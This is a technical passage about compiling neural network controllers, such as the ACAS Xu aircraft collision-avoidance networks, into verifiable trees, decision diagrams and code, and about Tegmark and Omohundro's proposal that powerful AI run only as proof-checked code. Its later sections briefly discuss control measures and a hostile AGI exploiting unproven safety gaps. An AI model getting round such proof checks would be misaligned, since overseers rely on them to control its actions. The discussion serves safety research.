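Ordinary training minimises the squared error of the scores, but the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them. The researchers penalised errors more heavily if they could change the choice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a later version of this loss, where e is the size of the error, N is the number of advisories and c is 40:

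| Error | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best advisory's score too high, or another's too low | e² |
| Another advisory's score too high | c × (e² + e) |
| Best advisory's score too low | c × (N − 1) × (e² + e) |

With five advisories and an error of 0.5, the three losses are 0.25, 30 and 120. The factor N − 1 reflects that each state has one best advisory and four others. The earlier papers used this kind of loss without adding e to e². With it, the large network reproduced 90–94% of turn advisories, up from 72–74%.

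The loss had the side effect of pushing the best score up and the others down, which widened the gaps between them. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores during flight, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early, and these adjustments were now too small to change which advisory the system chose. Julian and colleagues solved this by including the adjustments when they determined the best advisory for training. They also removed an abrupt penalty from the training scores, because networks represent sudden jumps poorly, and added it back by formula afterwards.

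The networks were tested in ten million simulated encounters. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The first set of 45 networks had 25% more of these collisions than the table. After both changes, the networks' rate was 1.45 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table, a difference too small to show that the networks are safer. They reversed the direction of a turn more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for the table.

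### What the averages left out

Most states need no turn, so a network can have high average accuracy and still do badly when there is danger. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five published prototype networks with the ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the states marked "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of the states that require a turn.

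The networks probably learned from an earlier version of the policy, since these tables contain about 450 million states in total, compared with 120 million in the 2018 table. This may explain part of the disagreement.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the networks actually prevent collisions. Earlier proofs mostly concerned single decisions, such as turning when an intruder is straight ahead. Bak and Tran also modelled the movement of both aircraft, under generous assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Their method works backwards from a collision:

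1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small groups by position, heading, speed and previous advisory.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep the states in which the networks give the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range.
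5. If a path leads back outside the range, replay it without rounding. If the aircraft now miss each other, use a finer grid and search again.

The search usually found a real collision path in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder was approaching the drone from behind. The drone was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back. In another, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180° to 180°. These two angles are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

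Random simulation rarely finds such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulations produced 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 14 such batches would produce about one collision in total.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, faster than most airliners cruise, with intruders of any speed in the system's range. They found a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof covers only the version with rounding. They didn't analyse the original table, so it isn't clear how many of the collisions come from the conversion. Some involve a slow drone that gets its first advisory too late to escape, and the table might fail in those cases too.

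### Proving safety by reachability

Julian and Kochenderfer showed in 2019 that networks of this kind can be provably safe, at least in simpler systems. They built two open-source systems inspired by ACAS X, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used the tool ReluVal to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. From these advisories and the limits on the aircraft's movement, they calculated which cells the encounter could reach, in one-second steps. If this set of cells stops changing and never includes a near-collision, the system is safe for as long as the encounter lasts.

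The calculation treats every advisory found in a cell as possible throughout the cell, so only a "safe" result is conclusive, as with the boxes of states for cart-pole. VerticalCAS took 5.5 hours of processor time and HorizontalCAS took 227 hours. Both passed, although their networks give a different advisory from their tables in 5.1% and 2.1% of states, respectively.

The proofs also showed that safety depends on the assumptions about the pilot. VerticalCAS remained safe when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not when the pilot reacted three seconds late. With that delay, the network could keep reversing its advice because the pilot was still following the previous advisory. A rule blocking a second reversal made the system safe again.

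HorizontalCAS tolerated almost no variation in the aircraft's turn rate. Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts, recalculated the table and trained new networks, which tolerated variations of 0.2° per second but alerted more often. They couldn't prove safety when the intruder was as fast as the drone or when position measurements were off by up to 5%. The main proof fixes the speeds at 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder, so it doesn't contradict Bak and Tran's results for the whole range of speeds. At those two speeds, Bak and Tran took about a minute to prove that the rounded version of their larger networks was safe.

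### Safety nets

A safety net keeps the network but corrects every known disagreement with the table. The version by Christensen and colleagues works as follows:

1. Train the network on the whole table.
2. Run it on every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store each point where they differ, together with the correct advisory.
4. During flight, round the current state to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the store, use the stored advisory. Otherwise, use the network's.

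The result matches the table at every grid point, however bad the network is. A better network only makes the store smaller. As with Jia and Rinard's networks, the guarantee depends on rounding the inputs to the grid. An earlier safety net from 2021 used verification tools to check whole boxes of continuous inputs, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for the open-source horizontal and vertical systems. The horizontal networks were right at 99.65% of grid points, and the whole system used 4.76 MiB. The vertical networks were right at 97.77%, but that system used 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the stored exceptions. Decisions took 20 and 46 microseconds on an ordinary processor, well within the one-second cycle.

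The paper compares these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for a much larger ACAS X table. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the best advisory for each point on the same grids. The horizontal system has about 2.2 million grid points and the vertical one 36.5 million, so at one byte per point the lists would take up 2.2 MB and 36.5 MB, both smaller than the safety nets.

Exceptions use a lot of memory because each one takes up more than 200 bytes, including its coordinates, which a plain list doesn't need. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, less than the plain list. They also warn that the full ACAS X systems have far more states, so their safety nets would be considerably larger.

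### Decision diagrams for the same tables

Boniol and colleagues store the best advisories as binary decision diagrams rather than in a network, with one diagram for each previous advisory. They encode the other six quantities, which have between 10 and 41 grid values each, in a total of 30 bits.

They number the grid values with a Gray code, in which neighbouring values differ in only one bit. Going from 3 to 4 changes 010 to 110, whereas in ordinary binary it changes 011 to 100, which flips all three bits. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this numbering makes it easier for branches of the diagram to merge. Software that searches for a better order of the bits also reduced one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

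The five tables take up 944 MB each, and the diagrams 1.8 to 2.8 MB each. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the scores, since the advisories alone would need about 90 MB per table at one byte each. The diagrams are still more than 30 times smaller. Boniol and colleagues translated the diagrams into 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code against every entry in the tables.

They timed one of the diagrams and the prototype networks on ten million random states. The table gives the times in microseconds.

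| Device | Network, average | Network, longest | Diagram, average | Diagram, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 1.6 | 3,010 | 0.45 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 16,358 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 5,267 | 2.9 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 4,574 | 5.4 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 1,400 | 3.1 | 188 |
| Programmable chip (FPGA) | – | – | 1.4 | 2.2 |

On the small boards, the diagram was 25 to 70 times faster on average. On the desktop, it was only about 3.5 times faster, probably because desktop processors can do several multiplications at once. The longest run time matters most for a safety system, and run times on the programmable chip were by far the most predictable. The diagram used more than 70% of that chip's built-in memory but less than 2% of its logic blocks.

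On the desktop, looking up an advisory in the original table took an average of 123 microseconds, much longer than running a network. That seems too slow for data already in memory, so the measurement may include loading parts of the table from disk. In the 2018 tests, the table and the small networks were about equally fast.

An exact copy also reproduces any faults in the table. Boniol and colleagues used the diagrams to check ten properties from earlier work on the networks, and four failed for at least one of the five tables. They confirmed the failures by looking up the counterexamples in the tables. The earlier proofs covered only some of the 45 networks, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. But engineers now have to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

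### Memory, speed and assurance

| Form | Source | Memory | Time per decision | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | Julian and colleagues | Over 2 GB | The reference | Simulation |
| One large network | Julian and colleagues | 2.4 MB | 50 times the table's | Simulation |
| 45 small networks | Julian and colleagues | About 2 MB | 0.97 times the table's | Simulation, but Bak and Tran found collisions with similar networks |
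| Networks for simplified systems | Julian and Kochenderfer | 442 KB (horizontal), 103 KB (vertical) | – | Proof of no near-collision under the assumed movements |
| Safety nets for simplified systems | Christensen and colleagues | 4.76 MiB (horizontal), 222.83 MiB (vertical) | 20 and 46 microseconds | Same advisory as the table at every grid point |
| Five decision diagrams | Boniol and colleagues | 11.9 MB | 0.45 microseconds on a desktop, 3 to 7 on small boards | Same advisory as the table at every grid point |

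For a drone that meets one intruder at a time, the decision diagrams look like the best choice. They fit easily within 120 MB, run quickly on cheap hardware and give the same advisories as the table.

The diagrams can't yet handle several intruders, because ACAS Xu then has to combine scores that they don't store. For example, turning left may be best for avoiding one aircraft and turning right for avoiding another, while a third option is nearly as good for both. ACAS Xu can't find that third option from the best advisory for each aircraft alone. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets have the same limitation, since they store only advisories and their networks are trained to pick one. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding scores to the diagrams would take about 15 more bits and make them much larger. The 45 networks from 2018 produce scores, but their advisories aren't guaranteed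 to match the table.

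## How far the strategy reaches: perception, many inputs and large models

Most of the compiled policies so far take as input a short list of named quantities, such as a cart's position or the distance to another aircraft. Compiling is much harder for a policy that takes camera images, which contain thousands of numbers that mean little individually, or for a large language model, which draws on knowledge of many subjects.

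### From pixels to named quantities

The VIPER tree that played Atari Pong received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, while the network it was compiled from received the screen image. In a game, software can supply these values reliably. A robot usually needs a second neural network to estimate them from camera images, and a proof about the tree doesn't cover that network.

A tree that tests pixels directly would avoid the second network but could be enormous. Suppose a screen has 100 × 100 pixels, the ball lights up one of them, and the paddle should move left if the ball is in the left half. As long as every tested pixel is dark, the ball could be at any untested one, so the tree can't decide until it has tested all 5,000 pixels in one half. A slanted split that adds up the left half's pixels needs only one test, but this works only because the rest of the screen is dark.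 In a photograph, shadows and other objects would also change the sum.

If the second network stays, engineers can work out how much error the tree tolerates. At x = 0.8 and v = 1.2, the six-leaf cart tree pushes left as long as each reading is off by less than 0.7. To prove that the network's estimates are always that accurate, a verifier would need a precise definition of every image that could show the cart in that state, whatever the background, lighting or smudges on the lens, and nobody knows how to write one. Testing can only estimate how often the error is too large. If that happens in one image out of 10,000 and the camera takes ten images a second, the tree gets a bad reading about once every 17 minutes.

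None of the attempts to close this gap fully succeeds. Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man trees still depend on the network that reads the screen. Geng and colleagues' statistical guarantee for image-based controllers covers perception as well as control, but only for random starting states and the kind of images in their simulations. A verifier could also analyse the perception network together with a program that draws an image for any given state. The combined system would have few inputs, but the proof would cover only images the program can draw.

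For now, the most practical option is to prove that the tree works for every perception error up to a stated size, and then test whether the perception network's errors stay within that limit.

### Functions with no small tree

Some functions have no small tree even when the inputs are clean yes/no values. One example is parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are "yes". Suppose a lamp has 20 switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. Flipping any one switch changes whether the lamp is on.

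A tree that tests one switch at a time must test all 20 on every path, because any untested switch could still change the answer. The tree therefore has 2²⁰ leaves, or just over a million. With 30 switches, it has more than a billion. No extraction method can reduce this number, because no smaller tree exists.

Allowing the tree some errors hardly helps. If all settings of the switches are equally likely, a leaf that doesn't test every switch covers as many settings with the lamp on as with it off, so it is right half the time. Only leaves that test all 20 switches do better, and each covers less than a millionth of the settings, so a tree with 1,000 leaves is right in at most 50.05% of cases.

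Other forms can represent parity compactly, however. A state machine that reads the switches one by one needs two memory states, and a decision diagram needs 39 tests. A tree that can test how many switches are up needs only 21 leaves. If a policy has no small tree, another form is worth trying.

Some functions have no short description, whether as a tree, a table or a program. There are 2^(2²⁰) different yes/no functions of 20 switches, but only 2^k descriptions of k bits, so most of these functions need about 2²⁰ bits (128 KB) to write down. A trained policy isn't a random function, and it never needs a description longer than its own network, but a much shorter one may not exist.

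### When a small tree exists

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies which yes/no functions, such as whether to push left, small trees can approximate using tests the designer chooses. The main theorem requires the tests to have a finite VC dimension, which limits the number of ways they can divide a set of points. Tests that compare one variable with a threshold qualify, and so do slanted splits if the number of inputs is fixed.

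Exactly one row of this table then applies. In the examples, the target is whether a point lies inside a disc.

| What trees can achieve | Example |
|---|---|
| For some data, they can't get arbitrarily close to the target | The tests use only the horizontal coordinate, so they can't tell the centre from a point far above it |
| They can get as close as anyone likes on any data, but no limit on their depth follows from the accuracy alone | The tests are straight cuts in any direction, and the data may lie extremely close to the disc's edge |
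| One fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and all data | The cuts are the same, but points in a thin ring around the disc don't count |

In the last example, the tree can use a polygon whose sides run through the ring. Eight cuts are enough if the ring's width is a tenth of the disc's radius, and 23 are enough if it is a hundredth.

The theorem rules out anything in between, such as a depth that grows slowly and predictably with the required accuracy. The proof uses boosting, a way of combining weak rules into a strong one. If trees of some fixed depth do slightly better than a coin flip on all possible data, a majority vote among a limited number of them can be almost perfect, and one can join those trees into a single deeper tree. Otherwise, one can construct data for which any proposed depth limit is too low.

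The cart's rule, 2x + v > 0, belongs in the middle row if x and v vary continuously and each test uses one variable. A staircase with more steps follows the slope more closely, but any fixed number of steps misclassifies some points if the data lie close enough to the slope. With slanted splits, the rule belongs in the bottom row, because one test represents it exactly. So when trees keep growing without becoming accurate enough, changing the permitted tests may help more than changing the algorithm.

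In practice, much of the data may fall near the boundary, because a controller that balances something may keep the system close to the point where it switches between left and right. The two actions often have almost equal Q-values there, such as 10 and 9.9, so an engineer can accept either one and count only mistakes that reduce the Q-value by more.

A fixed depth can still be large. Parity with 20 switches is in the bottom row because a tree of depth 20 represents it exactly, but that tree has about a million leaves. Bressan and colleagues also give a formula for the depth that covers any kind of test. Even if trees of depth three are always right at least 60% of the time, the formula allows several hundred levels for 99% accuracy. They prove that suitable trees exist but leave open how to find them efficiently.

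### When extraction is easier than learning

Even when a small tree exists, finding it from data can be hard. Boix-Adserà (2024) proved in *Towards a theory of model distillation* that extracting the tree from a trained network can be much easier.

Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of random examples is NP-hard. The running time of the best known approximate method grows roughly as d^(log s) for d inputs and a tree with s nodes, so doubling the tree's size multiplies the time by about d. The problem remains NP-hard in general even when the method can query the network on any input. Methods such as VIPER use only the network's outputs, so they have no general guarantee of finding a small tree efficiently.

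Boix-Adserà's algorithm also reads the activations, which are the outputs of the network's internal neurons. It relies on three assumptions:

- All inputs are 0 or 1.
- The network computes exactly the same function as some small tree.
- For every path that starts at the top of that tree, some weighted sum of the activations equals 1 when the input passes all the tests on the path and 0 otherwise. The weights must not be too large.

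The third assumption is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, for which researchers have found evidence in many trained networks. One path in the braking tree from the section on target representations is "a = 1 and b = 1".

The algorithm builds up these paths from single tests:

1. List every condition with one test, such as "a = 1" or "a = 0".
2. Try to express each condition as a weighted sum of the activations, and keep those that fit well.
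3. Extend each remaining condition by one more test in every possible way, and return to step 2 until the conditions are as long as the tree is deep.
4. Combine the remaining conditions into the tree that agrees with the network most often.

The list stays manageable because a network with weights of limited size can represent only a limited number of such conditions. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial. For other distributions, it may also double with each extra level of the tree.

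Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to copy random trees with 100 inputs, using five trees of each depth. The practical version kept a fixed number of the best-fitting conditions at each level.

| Depth of the true tree | Conditions kept per level | Inputs on which the extracted tree was right | Share of possible conditions tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 0.15% |
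| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 100 | 87–97% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97–100% | 0.02% |

These results support the third assumption for networks that learned a small tree. A network that learned to drive or walk may not contain one, and Boix-Adserà points out that networks do learn functions that no small tree can represent.

Querying the network is enough when a function depends on only a few of its inputs. If 5 out of 100 inputs matter, learning the function from noisy examples could take on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, steps, according to a standard conjecture. With a trained network, one can start with two examples that get different answers and change one toward the other, using each query to halve the set of inputs that differ. About seven queries identify one of the inputs that matter. CART can miss such inputs. If the function is the parity of those five, no single test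 separates the answers, so CART has no basis for choosing a relevant input for its first test.

Extraction may also need few examples. If trees can match every network of a given kind arbitrarily closely, the number of examples needed is on the order of log(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the permitted error rate and δ is the chance of failure. With both at 1%, this is about 460, up to a constant factor, regardless of the network's size. But this result doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm. When no tree matches the network, as with most of the small trees in earlier sections, finding the best approximation can take far more examples, and for some kinds of model no finite number is enough.

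The theory also assumes that inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. The states a policy visits don't, so even a tree extracted this way would need a training loop like DAgger's.

### A proposal to turn large models into verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to apply the idea of learning first and converting later to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They propose that powerful AI should run only as code that comes with a machine-checkable proof of safety. Producing such code involves four tasks:

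1. Discover the necessary algorithms and knowledge. Neural networks already do this well.
2. Write a specification of what the code must and must not do. People should stay in charge of this, with help from AI.
3. Produce code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

Secure hardware would run only code that has a valid proof. The AI could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. That program can be very short (one checker for the Metamath proof system has 300 lines of Python), so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

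Tegmark and Omohundro expect the code to perform as well as the network. A network can improve through many small adjustments to its weights, whereas a search through possible programs can't be guided in this way. This advantage matters only during training, so other software should be able to do the same job afterwards. Ba and Caruana's speech experiment supports this argument, but they transferred what the network had learned to another network. The code must also be simple enough for a proof tool to handle, which is a much stricter requirement.

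An AI could produce the code by writing down what it knows, as a scientist writes down a law of motion. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AGI could do this for all its knowledge, and that by then it might be too late. A second AI could instead analyze the first one's network using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks calculate their outputs.

### Programs recovered from networks

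*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that converts small recurrent networks into Python. MIPS trains the smallest network it can find for a task, simplifies the weights, and groups the memory values into clusters that stand for bits or whole numbers. It then lists how each cluster leads to the next and searches for a short formula that reproduces the list.

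MIPS converted trained networks into correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. Each task turned one or two lists of numbers into another list, for example by adding two binary numbers. The researchers had first removed every task that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so all 62 networks had found a correct solution. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that saw only examples of each task, wrote correct programs for 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't.

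For binary addition, the memory formed four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carried bit. The resulting program adds digit by digit and carries, as people do on paper. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that it works for binary numbers of any length, though they had to do part of the proof by hand. This is the whole process that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, on a very small scale.

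MIPS also converted a network that computes the parity of all bits seen so far. This task needs only one bit of memory, although no small tree can compute it. But MIPS failed on the parity of the last four bits. It often failed when noise blurred the clusters, or when the network stored information in continuous values instead of separate states, as it did when finding the most common number in a list.

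*Weights to Code*, a 2026 successor to MIPS, extracts Python from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This transformer has a design that makes extraction easier, so the method is a way to train new models rather than convert existing ones.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates ordinary small transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble a transformer's. If a simple linear step can replace the network's normalisation, the first translation is exact but can be extremely long. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network gave 56 lines and a four-layer network gave 16,201,616. The researchers then removed everything that had little effect on the output, which left three lines in both cases. The short program counts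 each character and picks the most frequent.

The method works best on networks that have learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The networks handled the longer strings on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Extraction succeeded for all eight of those tasks and nine of the 14 languages. It failed for the other three tasks and three languages, where the networks couldn't handle the longer strings.

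Success here means that the program makes the same predictions as the network throughout at least 90% of the test strings. A proof about such a program wouldn't automatically apply to the network, for the same reason as with an approximate tree.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces some of the attention heads in language models with short programs. Attention heads determine which earlier words the model uses at each point. The less closely a program matches the choices of the head it replaces, the worse the model tends to become at predicting text. Translating a whole language model into code remains a goal for future research.

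### Proofs have become much cheaper

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered producing the code and proving it correct to be the two hard tasks. Proving code correct has since become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

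The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check, for inputs under 64 MB and within a model of the processor and operating system. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 per test program. Nobody could read that much, so people have to rely on the proof checker, as Tegmark and Omohundro intended.

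These libraries were already ordinary code, so the project doesn't show that anyone can turn a large network into such code. The project is more directly useful for policies that engineers have already compiled. For example, Claude might be able to prove that the 1.5 million lines of C from Boniol and colleagues' decision diagrams never crash. But showing that their advice prevents collisions would still require a model of how aircraft move.

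### Objections and replies

#### Too much knowledge for short code

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They consider it more plausible that such models contain small programs for particular tasks.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal allows very long programs, though, if they consist of parts that a computer can verify separately. The 180 million lines of proof suggest that length alone is no longer a decisive obstacle. The harder problem is finding those parts. Human programmers divide their code into functions with clear purposes, but training doesn't reward a network for doing the same. The programs recovered so far each come from a network that learned one narrow task, so they offer little evidence about a model that learned thousands of tasks at once.

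#### Safety is hard to specify

It is harder to state precisely that a system never harms anyone than that a program never crashes. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this and suggest starting with requirements that are easier to write, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Meeting such requirements would be valuable even if nobody ever managed to specify safety in general.

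The problem already affects ordinary software. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that verifies software, find AI-written proofs very effective for finding bugs but warn that a proof covers only the specification and model behind it. As proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions becomes the main difficulty. If an AI also writes the specification, it may prove something true that isn't what people needed.

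#### No model of the world

A proof about a system's effects also needs a model of whatever the system affects. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when theories of physics change. He also suspects that any AGI design simple enough to prove safe would need an impossible amount of computing power.

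New physics is probably a smaller problem than the lack of any adequate model, since engineers already rely on approximate models of cars and aircraft. In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, an AI that designs molecules would refuse to produce a design unless it was provably safe for humans. Proving safety would require a model of the human body accurate enough to predict the effects of a new molecule, and nobody has one.

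Tegmark and Omohundro reply with a logical argument. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AGI might find it. This is a good reason to want proofs about computers and locks, where people can describe the whole system, but it doesn't help anyone build a model of biology or society. They list several open problems, including error limits for physical models, proofs about probabilities, and sensors that provably work. Even a perfect camera wouldn't close the perception gap, because a network would still have to interpret the image.

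They also suggest that the network could remain a black box, with no conversion, if it supplies a proof that each action it recommends is safe. Separate hardware could check the proof before allowing the action. This avoids having to extract a large model's knowledge, but people would still have to specify what "safe" means and model what the action would do.
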